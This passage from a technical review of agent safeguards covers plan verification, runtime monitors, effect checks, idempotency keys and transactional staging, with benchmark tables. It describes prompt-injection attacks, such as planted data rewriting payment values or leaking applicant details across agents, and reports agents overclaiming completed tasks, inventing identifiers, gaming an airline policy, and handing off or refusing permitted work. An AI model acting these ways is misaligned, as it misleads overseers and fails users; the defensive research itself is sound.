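If a plan still fails after the last retry, Soteria uses the best partly verified version. The agent that carries out the plan sees it as a shrinking checklist and may depart from it. A run-time monitor therefore checks every call against the same rules, and when it blocks one, the agent can use the checklist to find another way to proceed. In strict mode, Soteria allows only the calls in a fully verified plan.

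### What the plan contributes

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. Of these, 50 airline and 114 retail tasks came from τ²-bench, and 43 came from Toolathlon, which sets long jobs involving files, documents and the command line. They compared it with an agent that had no guard and with three run-time guards, including AgentSpec. The table gives safe success rates for Soteria and for the best of the four alternatives in each case:

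| Model | Airline: best alternative / Soteria | Retail: best alternative / Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative / Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

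The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. No Soteria run broke a rule, while the alternatives complied in at most 93% of tasks on any benchmark.

The largest gain, for Opus on retail tasks, came mostly from Opus making changes that it otherwise often left undone. Without a guard, Opus often gathered everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. When a plan named the change, Opus always went ahead with it.

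Verification itself contributed less than the headline suggests. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| Verification added | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| Run-time monitor added | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

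The monitor accounts for the perfect compliance and for most of the improvement in success. Verifying the plan probably contributed less because the agent could ignore a verified plan, so proving it correct did not ensure that the run was correct. A comparison in strict mode would better test what verification adds.

Soteria's lead with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks is also less certain than it appears. Over five repeated runs with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

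On Toolathlon, Opus without a guard completed 30.2% of the tasks, counting those where it broke rules, and Soteria completed 18.6%. Many of the violations were procedural, such as writing a file without reading it back, so someone who only wants the file might prefer the unguarded agent.

Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer sends a message, which raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and the cost per task fell from $0.97 to $0.43, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps.

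### Compliance with which rules?

The 100% figure refers to 98 formulas that people had validated. A language model drafted the formulas from the policies and tool descriptions. People then reviewed each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark, and added rules the model had missed. When He and colleagues audited the results, they still found wrongly encoded and missing rules, which they corrected.

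The monitor and the scoring use the same formulas, so the perfect score follows from the design, as it did for Agent-C. A policy breach that no formula describes doesn't lower the score.

In one of He and colleagues' examples, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, which they describe as a workaround the policy does not permit. Their formula for cancellation requires an earlier lookup showing business class, insurance or another valid ground. An agent would satisfy that formula if it upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, confirmed that no flights had been flown and then cancelled.

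The proofs also assume that the tool contracts describe the tools correctly. Soteria aborts a run if a tool's result contradicts its contract, but by then the tool has already acted.

### Steps that depend on what the agent finds

For the AgentDojo task "Pay the bill bill-december-2023.txt", a planner can predict both steps in advance: reading the file and sending the money. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks can't be planned this way. They built 60 tasks, each requiring the agent to respond to something it discovers, such as a checkout page that requires it to log in first.

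CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models tested. Without a defence, the same models completed between 10% and 60%. DRIFT, which makes an initial plan but has a validator that can approve departures from it, completed between 12% and 37%. Since Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, CaMeL's score of zero is weak evidence of how it would perform in everyday work, where some tasks are predictable. But because of this result, CaMeL's AgentDojo scores can't be expected to carry over to open-ended jobs.

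One remedy is to replan when the situation changes. In 100 simulated robot trials, *AEROS* (2026) reports a 70% success rate with a fixed plan and 100% with replanning after each step. *WebDART* (2025) let an agent revise its plan when it found useful filters on a shopping site, which raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.5% and cut the average number of steps from 32.9 to 18.2. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) similarly found that agents completed more subgoals with plans made after exploring a site, even though those plans matched human plans less closely.

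Replanning weakens resistance to attack, which none of these three results measures. If the planner reads what the agent found, a planted instruction can shape the new plan. Verifying the new plan against the same rules would stop forbidden steps, but not a permitted step that the user never wanted. The planner can also replan without seeing the results. A system called Fides does this by choosing one action at a time while hiding tool outputs from the planner. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that their version of Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for their version of CaMeL, with similar task success over five attempts.

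Developers can also have the planner write branches in advance for the situations the agent might encounter. Foerster and colleagues did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Before the agent acts, its plan calls a separate model to describe the screen and test a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the answer determines which branch runs. A typical plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in plans for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

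Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete while watching the screen, this design completed 31 in a single attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. Reaching 62 in practice requires a way to identify the successful attempt, and extra attempts can have lasting effects when actions are irreversible. Branches in the plan can handle situations the planner foresees, such as a browser that is already open. They don't help when the next instruction is in a document and the planner can't predict it.

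The last option is for the agent to stop and ask a person. Li and colleagues ruled this out by telling agents to finish every task without confirmation, because otherwise they often stopped to ask for it. A question about a change of plan can be more informative than an ordinary permission prompt because it can include what the agent has done, what it found and which steps it now wants to add. Tallam and Miller suggest allowing reads after a basic check, asking for light confirmation of changes within the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for irreversible or external actions. They don't directly test this scheme, and it would be less effective if the person approved prompts by habit.

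For most work, combining these approaches seems better than relying on any one of them. Branches can cover routine variations with little overhead, and replanning is fairly safe as long as the new steps only read data the user has allowed and can't send it anywhere. If the agent proposes a new irreversible operation because of something it discovers, a person should decide whether to allow it, and these requests should be rare enough to get proper attention.

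### Harmful values in a correct plan

A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that its operations use. To pay the December bill, the agent plans to read the file and send the money, but it has to get the account number from the file. If an attacker has changed that number, the agent carries out the right operations in the right order and pays the attacker. Similarly, in the calendar example, a planted instruction can't add an email, but it can rewrite the one to John Doe.

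How much harm an argument's value can do depends on how broad the operation is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a plan that commits only to the commands `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. An attacker who controls the arguments could use these commands to collect sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

CaMeL's policies are meant to catch such values, but a policy against account numbers from untrusted files would also block the bill payment the user asked for. The bank would need another source for the account number, such as a list of approved payees. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without such policies, as did Foerster and colleagues, so their results measure only the protection a fixed plan gives.

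False information can also send a valid plan down the wrong branch. If the model that reads the screen mistakes a fake cookie banner for a real one, the plan's ordinary step for closing banners may open an attacker's website. Policies are hard to write here because the coordinates of a click don't show what it will do unless the policy also accounts for what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and using a second model to confirm, but attacks got past both.

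A value is most dangerous when the permitted operation sends it to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants. The first agent fetched the data, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its instruction to the third, which handled messages. That instruction also included a command planted in the database. The third agent treated the whole instruction as trusted, so it wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

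The solution was to give agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for data, which the receiving agent's planner never reads. An interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and none with the two channels.

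## Checking the effect of each action independently

Plan verification relies on each tool doing what its contract specifies. If a payment tool returns "paid" when no money has moved, every later step is based on false information. To find such errors, an effect check runs after an action has changed the environment from state s to state s′. It tests whether the action's postcondition holds in s′, for example "the account shows exactly one payment of 50 euros to Ana".

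An effect check is independent if it reads the state itself, the agent can't alter it, and it doesn't share the errors the agent is likely to make. Clark and Wilson's integrity verification procedures were an early version. The evidence that developers often use instead fails at least one of these conditions:

| Evidence that an action worked | Reads the state? | Beyond the agent's control? | Free of the agent's likely errors? |
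|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | No | No | No |
| A success code from the tool | No | Yes | Yes, but the tool may make errors of its own |
| A second call to the same model, shown the trace | No | Partly, since the agent wrote some of the trace | No |
| A separate program that queries the database | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't edit the program | Mostly |

Agents' own reports are poor evidence of what their actions did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the actual state of AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. The kinds of agent that explicitly announce completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine recent models on simulated services and found that they reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had carried out an action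 twice. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the model's misaligned behaviours in coding, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them.

A second call to the same model is a weaker check than it seems, because the model is likely to repeat its own mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Judges that read the trace can also be misled by long, complex sequences of actions, which they treated as evidence of success in the AppWorld tests.

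A separate program can also repeat the agent's errors if the agent wrote it or its author misunderstood the task in the same way. The program has to check something that differs between success and failure. The Gemini agent's check of the source folder could not distinguish the two, because the folder would have been empty either way.

### A verifier with three answers

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries the tool's reply to the agent, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. When a request times out, the response channel has failed, but the action may still have taken effect.

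Their solution is a wrapper around each tool, with a verifier that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier only reads, so running it again is always safe. It tests the whole postcondition, not just whether a record exists. For an invoice, it checks that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount, because a request that failed halfway may have left an incomplete row. Someone has to write these conditions for each task.

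A call goes through these steps:

1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeat of the same request and ignore it.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a definite failure, the wrapper accepts it.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and runs the verifier.
4. On "true", it reports success. On "unknown", it waits and reads again. On "false", it sends the request again with the same key.

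Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite, in 300 runs. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. These are the shares of runs that produced a duplicate effect:

| Chance of a timeout | Customer task: retry only / wrapper | Invoice task: retry only / wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% / 0% | 32% / 0% |
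| 20% | 44% / 16% | 52% / 16% |
| 35% | 72% / 20% | 76% / 20% |

With 25 runs per cell, four of the six differences are statistically significant. The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the other agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. In a separate experiment, verification without retries did at least as well as the full wrapper, with about 80% task success and 20% duplicates, compared with about 72% and 28%, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking the effect of an action before acting again.

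The published procedure has two weak points. It accepts a success code without running the verifier, so it would miss an action that only partly worked but returned "success". And when it runs out of attempts, it returns "failure" even if the last answer was "unknown". This is dangerous for a payment, because whoever reads "failure" may pay again.

### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent pays a supplier 50 euros, the request times out, and a search of recent payments finds nothing. It is tempting to treat this as "false" and retry. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out that three different situations fit the evidence:

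| What happened to the first request | Payments after a retry without the key | Payments after a retry with the original key | Payments if the agent does nothing yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed for good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is still in progress | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It went through, but the list is out of date | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can't tell which row it is in, so a retry without the key is a gamble even if it happens to work. Liu and colleagues' rule judges the retry by the evidence available at the time:

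retry allowed = (the original key prevents a second payment) ∨ (in every situation that fits the evidence, the first request has ended without paying)

An empty list satisfies neither condition. The verifier should return "unknown", and the next action should be another read.

Li proves that reads alone can't always show whether a payment request has failed or is only slow. Any procedure that relies only on what it observes, and always completes the payment by time T if the first request has failed permanently, must send a second request by T when that happens. If the first request is only slow and takes effect well after T, every read until then returns the same result as if it had failed. The procedure therefore sends the second request in this case too, and the supplier receives both payments.

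The proof doesn't apply if the bank guarantees a maximum processing time Δ. If the list of payments also lags by at most λ, an empty list proves failure after Δ + λ. If these limits are 90 and 120 seconds, the agent has to wait three and a half minutes. Few services document such a limit. When Li drew the delays from a long-tailed distribution, even an hour of waiting per run prevented fewer duplicates than keys did.

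Better models help only with the easier part of the problem, where only the reply is lost and a read can reveal what happened. In Li's 25,930 runs, the strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of these cases, but in 56% of cases where the first request was still in progress. For such delayed requests, Liu and colleagues quote duplication rates of 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra. Letting the software retry automatically cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

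Idempotency keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt also contained an invalid one labelled "Candidate recovery key", though GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly. Software outside the model can attach the key instead, which raised exactly-once success to 99% in Li's tests when every service accepted keys.

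Services delete old keys after a while, and some don't accept keys at all. If the agent has no valid key and no time limit to rely on, it should record the payment as unresolved and ask someone who can look it up at the bank.

### When a successful reply is wrong

*ToolGate* gives every tool a contract with a postcondition, but applies the postcondition to the tool's reply. The software keeps a record of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. When a tool returns a result, the software checks its structure, its type and its consistency with the trusted facts. If the result passes, the software updates the record and sends the result to the model. Otherwise, it discards the result.

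Checking a tool's reply against a postcondition keeps malformed and inconsistent results out of the model's later reasoning. This is useful for tools that look things up, but it doesn't independently check the effect of a tool that changes something. A well-formed reply of "paid" can pass when no payment exists, and discarding a bad reply doesn't undo a payment that went through. With GPT-5.2, *ToolGate* reports 45.5% success on tasks that involve managing code repositories, compared with 39.4% for the best alternative. That score covers the whole system, including its method of finding tools, so it doesn't measure how often a postcondition caught a wrong result.

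APIs commonly return wrong replies that look right. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter or a mistyped value. At least once, eleven of the databases returned a success code with an answer to a different question, in one case a count 691 times too large.

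Their system, SilentGuard, catches such errors by asking the database related questions whose answers must be consistent. Let N(A) be the number of records that meet condition A. For any two conditions A and B,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue has 120 human samples, of which 30 are blood samples. A working service returns 30 for "human and blood" and 90 for "human and not blood", which add up to 120. A service that ignores the blood filter returns 120 both times, which adds up to 240. If every record has a value for the field and the data doesn't change between queries, the two counts add up to the total for any service that applies its filters correctly, so a different sum proves that something is wrong.

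Dip and colleagues then compared what happens when different parties receive this evidence and act on it. They ran seven open models on counting tasks with faults of this kind:

| Arrangement | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% |
| A judge model sees only the reply, and its verdict blocks | 70.8% |
| The judge also sees the related counts, and its verdict is advice | 71.2% |
| The judge sees the related counts, and its verdict blocks | 6.1% |
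| SilentGuard withholds any count that fails the equation | 1.7% |

A judge without independent evidence was almost useless, because nothing in the reply looked wrong. Evidence without enforcement was almost useless too, because the agents still reported the number in 77.4% of the runs in which the judge had flagged it. Stronger models were no safer by default. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer in 89.4% of runs without a guard and in none with SilentGuard. When three GPT-5.6 models had to carry out the check themselves, their errors nearly disappeared, but their accuracy on tasks with no fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer.

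SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by reporting that the count could not be determined. Under faults, it did this 95.8% of the time, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. SilentGuard sends its extra questions to the same service, so a service whose wrong answers agree with each other will pass. A version that tried to repair the counts did worse in one important respect, returning 49 wrong counts marked as verified on the new faults.

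The experiments covered reads. Dip and colleagues also list a check for writes, that a later read must return what the agent wrote, but they did not test it.

### The case for checking first

A check after the action may come too late to help, as with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. It may also miss the damage. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an agent that asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file after someone has added a line near the top. The edit overwrites the wrong lines but completes without an error, so a system that rolls back on errors doesn't undo it. Tests also pass if they don't cover those lines.

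Althoubi compared ways of applying edits, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. When the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without reporting an error. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced and required an exact match never changed the wrong place. If the quoted code was missing or appeared twice, the edit failed visibly and the agent could try again. An applier that also accepted close matches, but rejected uncertain ones, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. However, it applied only 51% of edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a more permissive applier.

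For shell commands, Althoubi's verifier caught 95.8% of invalid commands while flagging 7% of valid ones, and took about 2.5 milliseconds per command. Checks on syntax and whether the program exists caught half the errors with no false alarms. These results are less relevant to safety than those on edits, since most invalid commands would have failed with an error message anyway.

StateMirror, the detector that tests a call's assumptions before it runs, offers similar savings. Shan and colleagues found that an agent typically needed three more steps and 22,400 tokens to recover from a call based on a false assumption. When they reran 79 such tasks with StateMirror blocking the bad calls, agents took 15.8% less time and used 11.8% fewer tokens, but they solved 48 tasks with or without it.

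Checking an action beforehand therefore takes few resources and, for edits, is very effective. But it can't establish facts that don't exist until the action has run, such as whether a payment that timed out went through or whether a service ignored a filter. A script may create a file or change an object while it runs, which is one reason StateMirror caught only 53% of the bad calls in runs that went on to succeed. Another program may also change the data between the check and the action. Althoubi acknowledges that the method doesn't cover valid commands with harmful effects.

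Althoubi's objection to later checks applies mainly to tests and reviewers that examine the wrong code. A program that compared the edited file with the original and flagged changes outside the intended function would find the overwritten lines. As with any useful check, someone must specify the intended change.

The two kinds of check cover different errors, and most important actions deserve both:

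| Action | Before it runs | After it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a function | The quoted code appears exactly once in the file | Only that passage has changed, and the tests pass |
| Pay a supplier | The payee is approved, and the request has a key | The account shows exactly one payment of the right amount |
| Delete an old volume | No machine uses it, and a backup exists elsewhere | Only that volume is gone, and the backup still opens |

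### Staging an action before it becomes final

Developers can often avoid the choice by staging an action, which means running it somewhere its effects aren't final, checking them there, and only then making them real. Databases have long done something similar with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect (commit) or all disappear (abort). *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to a whole task, which commits only if its result meets the required conditions. Otherwise the software rolls the changes back by restoring the earlier state, or compensates for them with a new action that offsets the old one.

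Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a runtime that works this way:

1. File changes and deletions go into a shadow copy. The agent sees its own changes, but nobody else does.
2. Messages and other external actions wait in an outbox.
3. The software records which results each change or message came from.
4. Before anything becomes final, it checks the whole set against the rules.
5. If the set passes, the software applies the changes and releases the messages. If not, it discards both.

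In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it was allowed to change. The command's text looked routine, and a sandbox would have permitted it. Cordon counted the files deleted in the shadow copy, found more than the policy allowed, and discarded the deletions before they reached the real folder.

Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 test workflows, while simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the types of risk that Cordon looks for, so the rollback results are better evidence than the perfect score. Cordon undid a failed step in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences in the files, mainly because Git doesn't track every file, and the task couldn't continue in any of the trials.

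Some actions can't run in a copy because they take place on someone else's computer. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the software can undo or delay them. Suppose an agent tries to book a hotel, a car and a flight, and then email the customer a confirmation. Atomix makes the hotel and car reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, possibly for a fee. It holds the email and sends the agent a reply that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and deletes the email.

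Database researchers described this use of cancelling actions in 1987 under the name "saga", and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes how a framework called SagaLLM, from 2025, brought it to agents. Compensation alone is inadequate when a task includes something irreversible. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 tasks in which an email should not have gone out because something else failed:

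| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring an earlier checkpoint and running again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Each method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The last row shows how much the results depend on the person who labels the tools. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends classifying actions in advance and requiring explicit authorisation for those that nobody can compensate for.

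Transactions also helped agents recover when tools failed. When 30% of tool calls had faults, agents using Atomix completed 57% of a set of shop tasks without leftover effects, while most other methods achieved 7% or less. Restoring a checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, at 53%.

A transaction can still end half done if it includes two irreversible actions, because Atomix must release one first and the second may then fail. Software on the agent's side cannot prevent this unless the outside services support a joint commit. Compensation is harder when several agents work on the same data, because another agent may already have relied on the change being undone. *Mnemosyne* (2026) partly addresses this by rejecting any compensation that would leave a valid record depending on an invalid one. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

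### An email, a backup and a bank transfer

The usefulness of each method depends on the action:

| Action | Staging | Rollback afterwards | Compensation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Hold it in an outbox | Impossible once someone has received it | Send a correction |
| Deleting a backup | Hide it now and erase it later | Possible until the final erasure | Make a new backup |
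| Making a bank transfer | Hold the instruction before it reaches the bank | Usually outside the agent's control | Ask for the money back |

Staging an email in an outbox is easy and only delays delivery. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a follow-up message as compensation for an email that has already been delivered, which is reasonable if the email gave the wrong meeting time. If it contained a customer list, a follow-up achieves almost nothing because the recipient still has the list. Staging also prevents only the mistakes that are caught before the email is sent. An email with the wrong attachment will still go out if nobody compares the attachment with the request.

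Making a new backup doesn't recover a deleted one, though it can look that way. The new backup copies today's data, so if the agent damaged the live database yesterday, it preserves the damage, and only the deleted backup had the earlier version. Delaying erasure, as Railway does for 48 hours, is much better. The check should happen before the delay ends, and the backup should be stored apart from the data it protects.

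A bank transfer is somewhere in between. Mohammadi and colleagues hold transfers until the whole task is ready and use a key to protect against paying twice. Once the money has arrived, a refund depends on the recipient. Even if the recipient refunds it in full, the payer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime, so Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. *Task-State Governance* recommends that an "undo" button show the user which steps it can't reverse.

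### Why the next step should wait

A check is of little use if the agent has already acted on the assumption that it will pass. The rule is that step k + 1 may start only when the check on step k has returned "true":

start aₖ₊₁ only if Qₖ(sₖ) = true

Here Qₖ is the postcondition of action aₖ, and sₖ is the state after it. If the check returns "false", the agent has to repair the step or stop. If it returns "unknown", the agent has to wait. In Gupta's session, this rule would have stopped the agent before the first move, because a check for the new folder would have returned "false". Agents don't reliably stop on their own. In almost a third of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never successfully repeated a command that had failed. It typically continued for another 18 steps and then failed the task.

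The delay varies widely. A local check takes milliseconds, so a hundred of them add less than a second to a run. On Cordon's test workflows, transactions raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when every approval request was granted. Checks take much longer on services that update slowly. The Sent folder in Li's simulated mail service lags by two minutes, so an agent that sent ten emails and confirmed each before starting the next would need 20 minutes.

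Most of this waiting is avoidable, because the agent only needs to wait for checks that the next step depends on. Ten separate emails don't depend on one another, so the agent can send them all and check them together after two minutes. It can also read files or draft text in the meantime. But it should not delete an original document until a check has confirmed the copy, or ship an order until the payment is certain, even if that takes an hour.

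Staging lets the agent continue for longer, since it can build on changes that aren't final and the software can discard them all together. But the agent may waste work on a plan that fails the final check. And if the next step needs the receipt number of a staged payment, that payment has to be checked and made separately before the agent can continue.

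## Whether blocking unsafe steps leads to safely completed tasks

Stopping an agent or making it wait can prevent harm, but it doesn't complete the customer's task, such as changing a flight or paying a refund. Experiments have found different rates of safe completion when software checks an agent's steps. In one, almost no runs reached the correct outcome while following the rules, and adding a verifier barely helped. In another, four short functions raised the share of correct outcomes by 12 percentage points.

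### Safe and unsafe success

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, score every run twice. Rᵢ is 1 if run i leaves the database in the correct final state and 0 if it doesn't. Vᵢ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule on the way. Over n runs:

task success rate = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n

safe success rate = (R₁(1 − V₁) + … + Rₙ(1 − Vₙ)) / n

unsafe success rate = task success rate − safe success rate

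An unsafe success is a correct result reached in a forbidden way, such as changing a delivery address correctly without confirming who asked for the change. Benchmarks that compare only the final database give such a run full marks. He and colleagues found that τ²-bench gave full marks to the agent that upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it.

Suppose 100 customers ask for changes that the policy allows, and in 25 of the runs the agent gets the right result by breaking a rule. Adding a gate that never misses a violation could lead to either of the last two columns:

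| Outcome | No gate | Gate; agent finds a permitted way in 15 of the 25 runs | Gate; agent never finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Unsafe success | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | 45 | 55 | 70 |
| Task success rate | 55% | 45% | 30% |

The gate stops every violation in both columns, so violation counts alone would not show the difference. Task success falls in both columns, but in the middle column the agent serves 15 more customers properly than it did without a gate.

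When the policy forbids a request, the correct final state is an unchanged booking. A block preserves that state as long as the agent explains the refusal and stops, so a gate can also raise task success on these requests.

### What agents do after a block

In one run in *The Verifier Tax*, the agent recovered well from a blocked step. A customer claimed to have booked a flight ten hours earlier and demanded a refund, but the record showed an older basic economy booking with no insurance. The verifier rejected the refund. The agent explained the policy, kept to it when the customer insisted, and passed the case to a human, which the benchmark counted as correct.

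Other agents get stuck. In one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues used, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

An agent may also take an unwanted action that the gate permits. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a gate on banking tasks in which an attacker had planted payment instructions. The gate refused every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent the money to someone the account holder had paid before, which the policy allowed.

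Some agents invent the data they lack. In a retail run that Sah and colleagues describe, the customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task and received full marks. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* presents such inventions as a reaction to blocked paths, but this agent had no verifier to block it.

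The survey also suggests why blocks might make agents less reliable. Blocked actions may be rare in models' training data, so an agent that has just been blocked would be in an unfamiliar situation, where each mistake makes the next more likely. None of the studies the survey reviews tests this explanation.

### Two small models with a language-model verifier

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 episodes on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, using two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. The second added a planning step and a verifier that reviewed each action before it ran. The third also gave the verifier the company's policy rules. The same model played every role, so it reviewed its own proposals. If the verifier rejected three proposals in one turn, the software carried out the last one anyway.

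Each cell gives the results for no verifier, a verifier, and a verifier with the policy:

| Model and tasks | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 25.3% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.7% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 20.0% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 26.0% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 5.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 4.4% / 2.9% |

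Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations. It was just as low without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rate. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax, though part of it came from the planning step.

The rule about accepting the third proposal had little effect. Only 28 episodes reached it, and when Sah and colleagues counted those episodes as failures, the number of successes fell by one.

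The paper's best-known figure is that the verifier caught up to 94% of unsafe actions. The results section gives it as 94.1% of the rule-breaking actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed on retail tasks, but the introduction and conclusion describe it as a share of episodes. None of the paper's tables contains the figure, and the episode version is hard to reconcile with them. For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the tables list 188 interventions with the plain verifier and 157 with the policy-aware one, each over 345 episodes.

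Even as a share of proposals, the 94.1% figure probably excludes the most common violation, invented or unsupported identifiers. The audit found these in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes, so they occurred in at least 625 of the 690 episodes that had a verifier. If those calls ran, a 94.1% catch rate would imply about 16 blocked calls for each one that got through, or roughly 10,000 blocks. The whole study recorded 2,414 series of consecutive rejections, and over 95% of them contained just one rejection, so the total was probably far below 10,000.

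The verifier's instructions help explain the gap. They required it to approve any tool that searches for a user's identity, and looking up "John Doe" uses such a tool. A fixed check that the customer had supplied the name and postcode would have caught the lookup. Sah and colleagues recommend a similar check that rejects identifiers with no source earlier in the session.

They also conclude that agents rarely recover from a block. Depending on the model and tasks, 6% to 26% of episodes with an intervention succeeded. But these agents rarely succeeded even without a block. In the designs with a verifier, 21.3% of episodes with no rejections or tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of episodes with only verifier rejections. The finding that GPT-OSS-20B never recovered from a safety rejection on retail tasks appears to rest on three cases.

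The audit may be too strict. The refund case above came from GPT-OSS-20B with the policy-aware verifier on airline tasks, a combination with a safe success rate of 0.0%. Either that run was not counted, or the audit marked its recovery as a violation.

### Fixed gates on airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues put four read-only functions in front of the airline tools. One checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, one checked baggage charges, one blocked changes to the number of passengers, and one required the agent to read a record before changing it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, correct outcomes rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%). A replication with new random seeds and three times as many runs found a rise from 30.8% to 43.1%.

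The gain was concentrated in the tasks where a gate blocked something:

| Tasks | Share of tasks | Correct without gates | Correct with gates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 where a gate blocked a call | 0.52 | 18 of 130 | 43 of 130 | 19.2 |
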